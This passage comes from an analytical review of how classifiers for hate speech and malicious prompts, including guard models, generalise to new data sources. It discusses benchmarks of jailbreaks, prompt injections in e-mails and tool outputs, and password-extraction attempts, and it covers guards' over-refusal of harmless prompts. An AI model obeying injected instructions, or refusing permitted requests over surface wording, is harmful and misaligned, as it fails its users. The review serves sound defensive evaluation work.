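| Trained on all the tweets, tested on a different dataset (SemEval 2019) | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The scores are F1 averaged over three classes (sexist, racist, neither) in the upper two rows and over two classes in the lower rows. When the test set contained only tweets by new authors, the systems found 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. So new authors from the same dataset lowered performance as much as an entirely new dataset did, which suggests that the systems had largely learned how a few people write.

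Arango and colleagues also tried to repair the training data. They capped each author at 250 tweets per class, added hateful tweets from another collection and tested on SemEval again. F1 for the hateful class rose from about 21 to 53 for one system and 62 for the other, which they took as evidence that both now generalised better. That is doubtful for Badjatiya and colleagues' system. Before the repair it flagged 12.5% of the hateful SemEval tweets and 4.1% of the others, and afterwards it flagged 64.4% and 57.6%. It flagged far more tweets of both kinds but was no better at telling them apart. Agrawal and Awekar's system did improve, from 13.2% and 6.5% to 87.3% and 67.5%, but it would be unusable as a filter because it flagged two-thirds of the harmless tweets.

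In a larger comparison two years later, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021, *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?*) brought the labels of nine English datasets into a common scheme and analysed the results of 1,698 classifiers to see what predicted success on other datasets. A classifier had to do well on its own dataset to do well elsewhere, but that wasn't enough. The categories in the training and test data and the share of unfamiliar vocabulary mattered about as much. Classifiers trained to detect "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" texts did better on other datasets than those trained on "hate speech", probably because openly abusive words are much the same across datasets.

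Researchers put these nine datasets together for the purpose, so even a classifier that passes on all of them might fail on a real platform. *HateDay* (2024) addresses this with a test set that represents a single day on Twitter across several languages and countries, so a score on it doesn't depend on where somebody chose to search for hate.

Mental health classifiers can also lose accuracy when the data source changes. Researchers usually infer the label from a proxy, such as a user's statement that they have a diagnosis, because clinical assessments of thousands of users are hard to get. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression classifiers on data from one social media platform and tested them on data from another. Accuracy fell substantially, and they found several confounding factors that could lead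 researchers to overestimate it.

A later study, *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures*, pooled 19,800 posts from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook. Its best model, a version of BERT adapted to writing about mental health, reached an F1 of 0.918 ± 0.005 on the pooled posts, but performance again dropped consistently when the platform changed. The ± 0.005 reflects variation across five training runs with different random starting points, not how much the score would change on a fourth platform.

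### Eighteen datasets of malicious prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied LODO to classifiers that protect language models from malicious prompts. These prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an e-mail. Fomin works at Zenity, a security company that may benefit from evidence that current tests are too easy, although the classifiers that did worse than expected were Fomin's own. Fomin presented the paper at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Workshop papers usually get a lighter review than main-conference papers.

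The benchmark has 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged one tiny dataset into a similar one, which left 17 for the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test. Of these 17, six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six contain both. Fomin mostly used linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the activations at the end of the user's message.

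The probe's AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, 0.997 on separate test prompts from the same sources, and 0.912 under LODO. The gap between cross-validation and LODO was therefore 8.4 points. For other models, Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 points (Gemma-3-27B), 15.4 (Qwen-3.5-4B) and 16.5 (Qwen-3.5-2B), though the two AUCs given for Qwen-3.5-2B, 0.998 and 0.829, differ by 16.9. Using a larger language model didn't help much, since the probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a LODO AUC of 0.910.

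The results vary widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. The table shows how the Llama-3.1-8B probe did on each of the eleven single-class datasets when that dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Correct verdict | Flagged as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | injections in the output of software tools | malicious | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | direct harmful requests | malicious | 90.8% |
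| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | malicious | 79.4% |
| LLMail | injections in e-mails | malicious | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | jailbreaks in several languages | malicious | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | direct harmful requests | malicious | 42.8% |
| Enron | office e-mails | harmless | 17.4% |
| 10k Prompts | varied prompts | harmless | 7.6% |
| SoftAge | prompts for practical tasks | harmless | 4.9% |
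| OpenOrca | instructions and questions | harmless | 2.0% |
| Dolly | instructions and questions | harmless | 0.4% |

Mosscap shows how easily a probe can learn to recognise the source of a prompt. Every prompt in the dataset begins with the same system message, which gives the model a secret password, "LIGHTHOUSE", and forbids the model to reveal it. A probe trained on prompts containing this message can flag the whole dataset without using the user's text. The probe classified 99.5% of Mosscap prompts correctly when its training data included other prompts from the same source, and 79.4% when it did not.

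The two e-mail collections may have biased the probe in opposite directions, because Enron's e-mails are all harmless and LLMail's are all malicious. If both are in the training data, the e-mail format does little to predict the label. Leaving out Enron makes nearly all the remaining e-mails malicious, which could explain why the probe then flagged 17.4% of Enron's e-mails, compared with 0.8% when it had trained on some of them. Fomin did not test this explanation. If it is right, part of the LODO gap comes from the procedure, because removing one dataset can create an imbalance that the full collection doesn't have. A developer would install the classifier trained on all the datasets, and it might handle e-mails from a new source better than the LODO figure suggests.

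Average accuracy on five of the six datasets that contain both classes fell by 12.5 points between cross-validation and LODO, so single-class datasets don't cause the whole gap. Fomin excluded the sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious.

### How good is an AUC of 0.912?

An AUC of 0.912 is far above chance, whereas a probe that had learned only the peculiarities of individual datasets should perform close to chance on a new one. But the probe ranks 8.8% of malicious and harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4% in cross-validation, which is a large increase for anyone relying on it.

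The figure may also overstate the probe's performance, because Fomin pooled the predictions for all the left-out datasets before computing it. Going by the dataset sizes in the paper, about 98% of the pairs combine a malicious prompt from one dataset with a harmless prompt from another. Many of these are easy to tell apart, as they were for the hypothetical filter that detected only biology. A transcript of software tools looks very different from a general-knowledge question from Dolly, whether or not it contains an attack. Within the six mixed datasets, where such differences matter less, AUC ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard.

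Pooling can also make the probe look worse than it is. A differently trained probe scores each left-out dataset, so a score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A change of source can therefore shift all the scores up or down without changing much of the ranking. The results for Gemma-3-27B suggest the same. Its LODO AUC was 0.920, slightly better than Llama's, but at a threshold of 0.5 the better of its two probes classified only 76.2% of prompts correctly, against 81.8% for Llama.

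This kind of failure is easier to repair than a missing ability, because an operator can reset the threshold with a few labelled texts from the new source. Many of Wang and colleagues' probes had a worse problem that no threshold could fix.

The comparison with those probes is the best support in Fomin's data for the view that classifiers fail because their training data lacks variety. Fomin's probe, trained on many sources instead of two, caught 42.8% of HarmBench and 90.8% of AdvBench, while those probes caught at most 30.5% and 43.4%. It also flagged less of Dolly. However, the two studies used different language models and far different amounts of data, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

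Some of the probe's performance on left-out datasets must also come from similar datasets that stayed in training. When Fomin left out HarmBench, AdvBench remained, and vice versa. When Fomin left out both, the probe's recall on the two together fell from about 70% to 44.6%. The harmless datasets also overlap. About 10.5% of the benchmark consists of exact duplicates that appear in more than one harmless dataset, so the probe had already seen some of the "new" harmless prompts. Removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap.

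Accuracy held up better on indirect injections. When Fomin left all three datasets of these attacks out of training at once, accuracy on them fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%. The probe could apparently recognise many of them without having trained on that type, though it missed many even when it had.

The LODO probe does less well when an operator can tolerate few false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 3% of harmless prompts, it caught 64% of direct harmful requests and 60% of indirect injections. At the same false-alarm rate, Llama Guard 3 caught 97% of the harmful requests and 27% of the injections. Llama Guard was trained specifically for harmful requests in conversation, whereas AdvBench and HarmBench together supply only 920 of the 105,000 prompts in Fomin's benchmark. With the threshold set to flag 0.4% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 20% of jailbreaks and 12% of attempts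 to extract a password.

### Measuring which features depend on one dataset

To find out where the gap comes from, Fomin first trained a classifier to predict which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. Using SAE features, it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The source is therefore easy to identify from the activations, but the malicious-prompt classifier does not necessarily rely on it.

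A further measure, which Fomin calls coefficient retention, looks at what the malicious-prompt classifier uses. A linear classifier gives each SAE feature j a coefficient wⱼ, and LODO produces a new coefficient each time a dataset is missing. Retention is the smallest ratio of a new coefficient to the original:

rⱼ = min over i of ( wⱼ without dataset i ÷ wⱼ with all datasets )

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 in the full classifier, and leaving out each of three datasets in turn gives 1.9, 1.8 and 0.1. The ratios are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05, so r = 0.05. Nearly all of this feature's weight depended on the third dataset. A negative ratio means the coefficient changed sign, so a feature that had counted towards "malicious" now counted towards "harmless".

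Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if r is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.5. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7, so a range would be a fair summary. The Llama share also rises from 25% among the top 20 features to 43% among the top 200.

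The retention measure does pick out weaker features. Features above the cut-off separated malicious from harmless prompts better on average and were active at more similar rates across the malicious datasets. But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut in the sense used here. Eleven of the 14 flagged features depended on datasets that contain only malicious prompts, and six of those features depended on Mosscap. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password attacks in the benchmark, so a feature that responds to attempts to coax out a password would lose most of its coefficient without Mosscap, even though it is real evidence of an attack. A feature that responds to the fixed system message would lose its coefficient in the same way, and the formula can't distinguish the two.

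Retention can also miss real shortcuts. If two malicious datasets share a format, a feature for that format keeps its coefficient when only one of them is left out, so r stays high. Leaving out both datasets together would reveal the shortcut.

### Evidence against the simple explanation

When Fomin removed all 14 flagged features, the SAE classifier's average AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. If those features caused the gap, removing them should have improved results on unfamiliar datasets. The paper's discussion describes the 0.001 drop as a change in pooled AUC, but its appendix shows that it is a change in the average over datasets. Results on individual datasets changed more, by +2.8 points on one and −2.4 on another, but the changes roughly cancelled out.

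Fomin concludes that other features compensate for the missing ones, and explicitly doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. But the experiment doesn't rule out shortcuts as the cause, because the search covered only the 50 features with the largest coefficients, out of 131,072 in the SAE. At the same cut-off, about 86 of the top 200 features would be flagged, and the experiment left most of those in place.

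Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. All but the last were tested on Llama-3.1-8B, and the figures are changes in average accuracy under LODO.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train a network to predict the label while hiding which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts so that every dataset counts equally | −1.0 |
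| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Weight prompts so that every type of attack counts equally | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the 22 flagged SAE features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Fomin compares these changes in accuracy with the 8.4-point gap in AUC. The measures differ, but the conclusion holds because the accuracy gap on the mixed datasets was even larger. Fomin also notes that the search for good settings was limited, so the first remedy might help more with better tuning.

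Removing the 16 directions lowered accuracy, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. Fomin also found that 9.2% of the probe's weight vector lies within those 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for random ones. Fomin therefore suggests that the signals for source and harm partly overlap, so erasing one also damages the other.

That is probably true of this benchmark, but it may be because of how the benchmark is built. Eleven of the 17 datasets have only one class. A direction that separates AdvBench from Dolly helps to identify the dataset and also separates harmful requests from harmless ones, even in a language model that represents harm perfectly. A benchmark in which every dataset contained both classes would give a much clearer answer, because a direction could then identify the dataset without predicting the label.

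### When the new source defines the label differently

A classifier can also lose accuracy on a new source because the people who labelled the new data understood the category differently. Its scores then fall even if it detects exactly what its developers trained it to detect.

Hate speech datasets often differ in what their labels cover. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) reports that texts labelled "hate speech" in one widely used dataset are very different from those labelled "sexism" and "racism" in Waseem and Hovy's, but fairly close to those labelled "identity hate" in a third. The review also describes two datasets where classifiers trained on one did well on the other. Researchers attributed this partly to similar search terms, so shared cues may explain some of the success.

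*On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) shows that a classifier's accuracy on new data depends heavily on what its training labels cover. A classifier trained on toxic Wikipedia comments recognised 94% of the abusive tweets in a different collection, but it was poorly suited to finding sexist or racist tweets. Only 12% of the abusive tweets belonged to the most openly offensive topic, so obscenities of that sort can't explain the 94%. The classifier did rely on such language to some extent, since it flagged 74% of the very few harmless tweets on that topic. Sexist tweets can be polite, and the classifier had not been trained to flag polite sexism, which is a simpler explanation for the poor results on sexism than reliance on shortcuts.

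Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) propose a method in which the developer writes down the intended definition of hate speech, measures how closely the model follows it, and then tries to find the step that caused any mismatch, such as the choice of texts, the labelling or the training. *DefVerify* reports gaps between the definition and the model's behaviour on six popular hate-speech datasets.

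Relabelling can show how much of a loss in accuracy comes from a change in definition. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on its own source and 80% accurate on a new one. A team relabels 1,000 texts from the new source under the original definition, and measured accuracy rises to 92%. Of the 15 points lost, 12 came from the change in definition and three from the change in texts.

Fomin did not do this, and the benchmark applies the single label "malicious" to prompts as different as requests for firearms, players' attempts to win a password game and, in a dataset called deepset, prompts that push for political bias. Deepset was difficult even without a change of source. The probe classified 80.2% of deepset's test prompts correctly after training on other prompts from that dataset, and 77.7% when it had seen none, so unfamiliarity with deepset did not cause most of the errors.

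### What would settle the question

A score of 0.99 on a random split is not evidence that a classifier has learned the category. When trained on sixteen other datasets, the probe caught only 43% of HarmBench's requests. But the gap between the two results doesn't show that the probe learned only surface features, because such a probe would not have caught that many HarmBench requests while flagging only 0.4% of Dolly.

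The rival view, that classifiers need more varied training data, explains those results better and also explains why performance fell so much when AdvBench and HarmBench were both left out. But none of these studies tested it by increasing the number of sources while holding everything else fixed. Those who think spuriousness depends on a classifier's purpose would add that an average over 17 datasets doesn't describe any actual use. For a company that screens office e-mail, the 17.4% false-positive rate on Enron matters, but the average nearly hides it. Fomin makes the related point that LODO understates the drop in performance in real use if the datasets were built in similar ways.

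A better experiment would start with about twenty sources that each supply both harmful and harmless texts, labelled by one team under one written policy. The researchers would train on 2, 4, 8 and 16 of them, keeping the total number of texts the same, and compute AUC separately within each source they left out. If variety is what matters, these scores should rise towards the random-split score as sources are added. If they level off well below it, either classifiers of this kind keep learning new shortcuts or the left-out sources contain kinds of harm that the training texts don't cover. Testing on left-out sources that contain only kinds of harm found in the training texts would separate these two cases. Fomin reports that each round of LODO with a linear probe takes minutes, so almost all the work would be labelling.

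## Does the verdict follow the meaning when the wording is held fixed?

A new dataset differs from the old one in topic, phrasing, labels and much else, so a drop in accuracy rarely points to a single cause. Minimal pairs give a more controlled test. The tester takes a text, changes it just enough to make the opposite label correct, and checks whether the classifier's verdict changes too.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model built around pairs of similarly worded texts with different labels, traces the method to two papers from 2020. Kaushik and colleagues revised documents until the correct label flipped, leaving most of the text alone. Classifiers trained on either the original or the revised documents failed on the other set, which suggests that edited texts have peculiarities of their own. Gardner and colleagues then generalised the editing method into "contrast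 sets", which are small label-changing edits to a dataset's test examples.

### Two pairs and two errors

The sentences in this table are invented. The last column gives the verdict of a crude rule that flags any text containing "kill" or a slur.

| Text | Correct verdict | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill the lights in the hall? | harmless | flags it (false alarm) |
| How do I kill the guard in the hall? | harmful | flags it |
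| Muslim families should be free to rent on this street. | harmless | passes it |
| Muslim families should be banned from renting on this street. | hateful | passes it (miss) |

The pair about the hall tests whether a classifier flags harmless text that contains a charged word, and the pair about renting tests whether it misses hateful text that contains none. A rule that flagged every mention of Muslims would also fail the renting pair, but by flagging the harmless version rather than missing the hateful one.

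Any classifier that reacts only to the words the two texts share will give both the same verdict. It will get half the texts right and none of the pairs, so it is worth counting pairs as well as texts. If a classifier is right on a share *a* of the texts, and the two sides are equally common, the share of pairs it gets entirely right lies between these limits:

2a − 1 ≤ pair accuracy ≤ a

The lower limit is zero when *a* is below one half. A classifier with 80% accuracy on texts may get as few as 60% of the pairs right.

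The scores behind the verdicts also show whether a different threshold would fix an error. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives the question about the lights a score of 0.80 and the question about the guard 0.97. It fails the pair because it flags both questions, but it ranks them correctly, so raising the threshold to 0.9 would fix the error. If both questions score 0.97, no threshold can separate them.

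Minimal pairs control only for the wording that the two texts share. A classifier could pass the renting pair because "banned" is common in hateful training texts, regardless of who is banning whom. To catch this, a tester needs another sentence, such as "Landlords who banned Muslim families from renting here broke the law", in which the same words are harmless. A good test suite therefore needs many pairs, with each charged word appearing in both hateful and harmless texts.

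### HateCheck and XSTest

HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) was an early suite of this kind for hate speech. It tests separate abilities, such as handling negation, slurs that a group has reclaimed, and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate and often repeat its wording). It also checks whether a classifier reacts to the mere mention of a group. Unlike a single F1 score, the results show developers which abilities a classifier lacks.

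According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), HateCheck showed that openly available hate-speech models had biases concerning women, disabled people and immigrants, and handled counter-speech and reclaimed slurs badly. Perspective API, Jigsaw's commercial scoring service, showed fewer problems but still had difficulty with counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs. HateCheck did not test dialects or implicit hate, meaning hate expressed through stereotypes, irony or coded language, so the good results covered only part of the problem.

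XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, applies a similar idea to requests for chatbots. It has 250 harmless prompts containing language that usually goes with harm, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?", and 200 harmful ones. Wang and colleagues' narrowly trained probes flagged many harmless prompts of this kind. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest's target as over-refusal, the tendency of a model to reject requests it should answer. The harmful prompts are needed because a guard that flagged nothing would have no false positives.

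### What a good XSTest score now means

LR-GUARD, a guard published in October 2026, shows how much scores have improved. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) built it from Llama 3.1 8B and describe it in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. Their earlier guard, ARBITER, writes out the most plausible innocent reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and compares them. LR-GUARD learns to do this comparison in its internal activations, without writing the text, which makes it about 19 times faster when it handles one prompt at a time. The design suits XSTest well because most of its prompts have both an alarming reading and an innocent one.

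LR-GUARD's makers measured its false-positive rate on XSTest at 4.00%, compared with 4.80% for ARBITER. Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that LR-GUARD recognises harmless prompts better. But the rates correspond to 10 and 12 of the 250 harmless prompts. LR-GUARD also missed 9 of the 200 harmful prompts, three more than ARBITER. These differences are too small to show which guard is better. Even if XSTest were a random sample of such prompts, 10 errors in 250 would be compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 7%.

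The 4% false-alarm rate on XSTest also doesn't carry over to every other dataset, so an operator who relied on it could get ten times as many false alarms as expected. The same version of LR-GUARD, trained on WildGuardMix, flagged 5.3% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, 9.1% in WildJailbreak and 40.1% in AEGIS2.0. The AEGIS2.0 figure is probably high partly because "unsafe" is defined differently there, a problem discussed in the previous section. A version trained on AEGIS2.0 itself flagged 16.5% of that dataset's harmless prompts.

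Developers have known XSTest since 2024, and some now train on material from it. HaloGuard's training data draws on 9,928 records labelled "XSTest safe" and 11,035 labelled "XSTest unsafe". XSTest has only 450 prompts, so nearly all of these records must be variants or additions. HaloGuard's developers left XSTest out of their seven main benchmarks, which was sensible, because a high score would have shown little about how the classifier handles unfamiliar prompts.

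A developer can also fit a guard to XSTest without copying any of it, by writing training prompts with the same sorts of wordplay. One way to detect this is to compare XSTest with another test of the same weakness. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran thirteen guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on both XSTest and PHTest. PHTest consists of automatically generated harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". These are some of their results:

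| Guard | XSTest, F1 | PHTest, harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 94.6 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90.8 | 80.2% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 88.8 | 87.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88.4 | 94.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 79.9 | 27.9% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 41.2 | 98.0% |

WildGuard had the best F1 on XSTest but flagged 23% of the PHTest prompts. F1 combines false positives and false negatives, so the columns aren't directly comparable. But if Lek and colleagues used all 450 XSTest prompts, an F1 of 94.55 means WildGuard flagged at most 23 of the 250 harmless ones, or 9%. Its false-positive rate would then be at least twice as high on PHTest, which was designed to measure the same thing.

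We would expect that result if WildGuard had learned the kinds of prompts that XSTest contains. But PHTest may also be harder, or include prompts that not everyone would call harmless. ShieldGemma's results show why a test needs harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. It let through 98% of PHTest's prompts, but its low F1 on XSTest almost certainly means that it missed most of XSTest's harmful prompts at the threshold used.

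A bad result on XSTest is still informative, since a guard that flags the question about bombing a school test has clearly reacted to a word, but a good result has become weaker evidence that a guard follows meaning. A tester could recover some of that evidence by writing new pairs of the same types and keeping them private. If a guard flags 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 15% of the new ones, and the new ones are no harder, familiarity with XSTest probably explains the 11-point gap.

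### Five commercial moderation services

Outsiders can't inspect a commercial service's training data, but they can send the service texts and look at the scores. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries, based on four datasets, to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective API.

Two of the datasets roughly match the two errors that minimal pairs expose. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about social groups, many of which are hateful but contain no slur or insult. HateXplain consists of short posts written by people, in which hate is mostly explicit, so slurs and the names of groups are common in harmless posts too.

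| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2%* | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

*The reported accuracy of 70.3% on this evenly balanced dataset would imply about 54%.

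All five services missed far more hate in ToxiGen and raised far more false alarms in HateXplain. This is what one would expect from classifiers that depend heavily on charged words, but thresholds explain some of the errors. Perspective API missed three-quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, yet its AUC there was 0.83, so it ranked hateful statements above harmless ones fairly well. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful statements but also raised more false alarms.

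No choice of threshold would have made Google's service accurate on statements about Jews. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless examples for this group, and the service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. Its AUC for the group, measured on a mixture of these statements and general ones, was 0.49, no better than chance.

To measure the effect of group names directly, Hartmann and colleagues swapped them. They drew up 34 pairs of neutral terms, each with one term for a marginalised group and one for a dominant group, and exchanged them in sentences while keeping everything else the same. This produced 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' artificial templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. Unlike a minimal pair, the two versions should have the same label, so a fair classifier would give them about the same score. The measure is a simple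 difference:

difference = score with the dominant group's term − score with the marginalised group's term

A negative value means that naming the marginalised group raised the text's hate score. For terms such as "gay" the average was −0.24. A harmless sentence that scored 0.40 with "straight" would score about 0.64 with "gay", enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. For the broader label "LGBTQ+" the average was only −0.05, so the services' scores depended more on the particular word than on the group.

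The effect also varied by service and by group. Amazon's service had the strongest bias against terms for Muslims and Jews, but only in harmless sentences, because in hateful ones other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum. Terms for Latin Americans usually scored slightly lower than the corresponding terms for white people. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

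Researchers on the team then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses, using a method that estimates how much each word contributed to the score. In 6% (Perspective API) to 27% (Microsoft) of the false alarms, the statement was otherwise neutral and its score came mainly from the name of a group. Amazon's service, for example, flagged a sentence reporting that Jews are the religious group most discriminated against in the United States. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses.

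Microsoft's service wrongly flagged the statement "latinos are NOT less intelligent than white americans", in which the names of the two groups had raised the score. Deleting "not" would complete a minimal pair with a hateful version, which the service would presumably flag as well. But negation explained at most 5% of any service's false alarms.

These percentages depend on human judgement. The two readers agreed moderately well (0.61 for false alarms and 0.59 for misses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They thought some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the dataset, because they considered 2% to 13% of the texts labelled harmless to be hateful, and 7% to 12% of those labelled hateful to be harmless. The services may also have changed since 2024. The swap test is the strongest part of the study because it doesn't depend on the datasets' labels in the same way. A neutral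 sentence should get the same verdict whether it says "gay" or "straight", whatever the right verdict is.

### A harmless twin for every kind of harm

Minimal pairs can also serve as training data because, like the varied collection described earlier, they balance charged words across the two labels. HaloGuard is the largest attempt to train on such pairs among the guards discussed here. Its developers, most of them at Astroware AI, released versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters in July 2026.

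They began with a written policy that divides harmful requests into 2,416 narrow subcategories. For each one, the policy lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses that a guard would most easily confuse with the harmful one. Under arson, for example, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation and teaching fire science. A language model then wrote harmful prompts and matching harmless ones on the same topic with the same vocabulary.

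The collection behind the training data has 155,769 harmless twins. Only 231,231 records have a pair number, fewer than the 311,538 needed to pair every twin with its own harmful text. The rule of one twin for each harmful text therefore seems to apply to subcategories rather than to individual prompts. The final dataset has about 1.26 million prompts in 46 languages. Of these prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden topic, and 17% are ordinary requests.

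The developers kept both halves of each pair, with all their translations and variants, in the same part of the data. If the harmful half were in the training set and the other half in the test set, the guard would already have been trained on the topic, and its score would partly measure recognition of that topic.

HaloGuard's developers produced all of its published results. The smaller model has an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks and the larger one 92.1, compared with 87.0 for the best of eight competing guards. The smaller model has a false-positive rate of 4.3% and misses 9.5% of harmful prompts. The larger model's false-positive rate is 3.5% in the HaloGuard report's abstract but 4.7% in its results table, so it is unclear whether the larger model raises fewer false alarms than the smaller one.

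These scores are good, but they don't show that the twins made the guard classify by meaning. HaloGuard also differs from its competitors in base model, training data size and languages. Its training data drew on the training sections of WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat, whose test sections are among the seven benchmarks. This is legitimate, but those test sections resemble the guard's training data more than a new source would. To isolate the effect of the twins, the developers would have to train the same model with and without them and test both versions on pairs that someone else wrote.

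The developers also reviewed 1,420 of the guard's errors and concluded that most of the apparently missed harm came from wrong benchmark labels. Some of those labels surely are wrong, but the reviewers judged each case by HaloGuard's own policy, so they would also count a label as wrong if the benchmark's makers would forbid a prompt that HaloGuard's policy allows.

### Watching the score as a prompt unfolds

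LLaDA-Guard tries to reduce reliance on charged words by changing what the guard has to predict. An ordinary guard reads the prompt and predicts one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Any feature that separates the training examples is enough for that. LLaDA-Guard predicts the prompt itself, once on the assumption that it is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe:

s = log P(prompt | unsafe) − log P(prompt | safe)

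The classifier flags the prompt if s is above zero. It uses a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the visible words on both sides. To estimate each probability, the classifier hides about 15% of the prompt, measures how well the model restores the hidden words under each label, and averages over three samples.

The formula resembles the naive Bayes classifier that did so well on Wang and colleagues' datasets. Both add up how much better each word fits one label than the other. In naive Bayes, "kill" always contributes the same amount, whereas in LLaDA-Guard its contribution depends on the visible words around it. If "the lights in the hall" is visible, "kill" may be about as likely under either label and contribute almost nothing. But if "kill" was much more common in unsafe training prompts regardless of context, it could still dominate the total.

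Lek and colleagues tested for this kind of dominance on XSTest. They showed each guard the first tenth of a prompt, then the first two-tenths, and so on, and recorded the probability of "unsafe" at each step. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from a low score to near certainty as soon as an alarming fragment appeared. LLaDA-Guard's scores rose more gradually. In one example, a request for a fictional character's credit card details, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the other guards' verdicts, and moving it elsewhere in the sentence could reverse them.

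A sudden jump is not in itself a mistake, because meaning can arrive suddenly too. After "How do I kill the", the next word decides whether the question is about lights or a person. What matters is whether the score comes back down when later words make the prompt harmless. These invented scores show the difference for "How do I kill the lights in the hall?":

| Words shown so far | Guard that recovers | Guard that does not |
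|---|---|---|
| How do I | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| How do I kill | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| How do I kill the lights | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| The whole question | 0.04 | 0.87 |

Both guards' scores jump at "kill", but only the guard in the last column has made an error. A smooth curve could also come from a guard that is generally less confident. LLaDA-Guard makes fewer errors with very high confidence than WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which is useful to an operator but doesn't show that its verdicts follow the meaning of the sentence.

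The final verdicts support this caution. WildGuard, with its abrupt jumps, had an F1 of 94.6 on XSTest, compared with 88.8 for LLaDA-Guard, but LLaDA-Guard did better on PHTest. On a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections, LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms, while WildGuard and Qwen3Guard raised more as the number of such words grew. Averaged over six datasets of prompts and replies, the F1 scores of LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard were nearly equal, at 84.9 and 84.8. LLaDA-Guard's own developers reported all these results.

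A further test in the same paper gives clearer evidence. Lek and colleagues moved the decisive phrase to different places in a prompt and added increasing amounts of neutral filler. Neither change altered the request, so the verdict should have stayed the same. LLaDA-Guard's accuracy hardly changed, but several of the other guards did much worse when the phrase came early in a long prompt. Those guards were sensitive to position, a surface cue unrelated to harm.

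### Cues left by the editor

Editing a text can introduce new surface cues while removing old ones. When a language model writes the altered version, its style may affect the grammar, length or word choice. Wang and colleagues' altered prompts, with phrases such as "lauder clothes", are an obvious example. If a model has rewritten only the harmless half of each pair, a classifier can separate the halves by detecting the model's style, and so score well on a test built from the pairs without understanding harm.

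The HaloGuard paper notes that a classifier trained on overly clean synthetic prompts learns "artifacts of generation", and it describes several sensible precautions. The same model writes both prompts in a pair in a single call, imitating the style of a real prompt. Disguises such as role-play, unusual formatting and encoded text appear on both sides. A simple test of these precautions would be to train a classifier on style alone, using features such as punctuation, sentence length and common function words. If it could separate harmful prompts from their twins, some stylistic cues would have survived.

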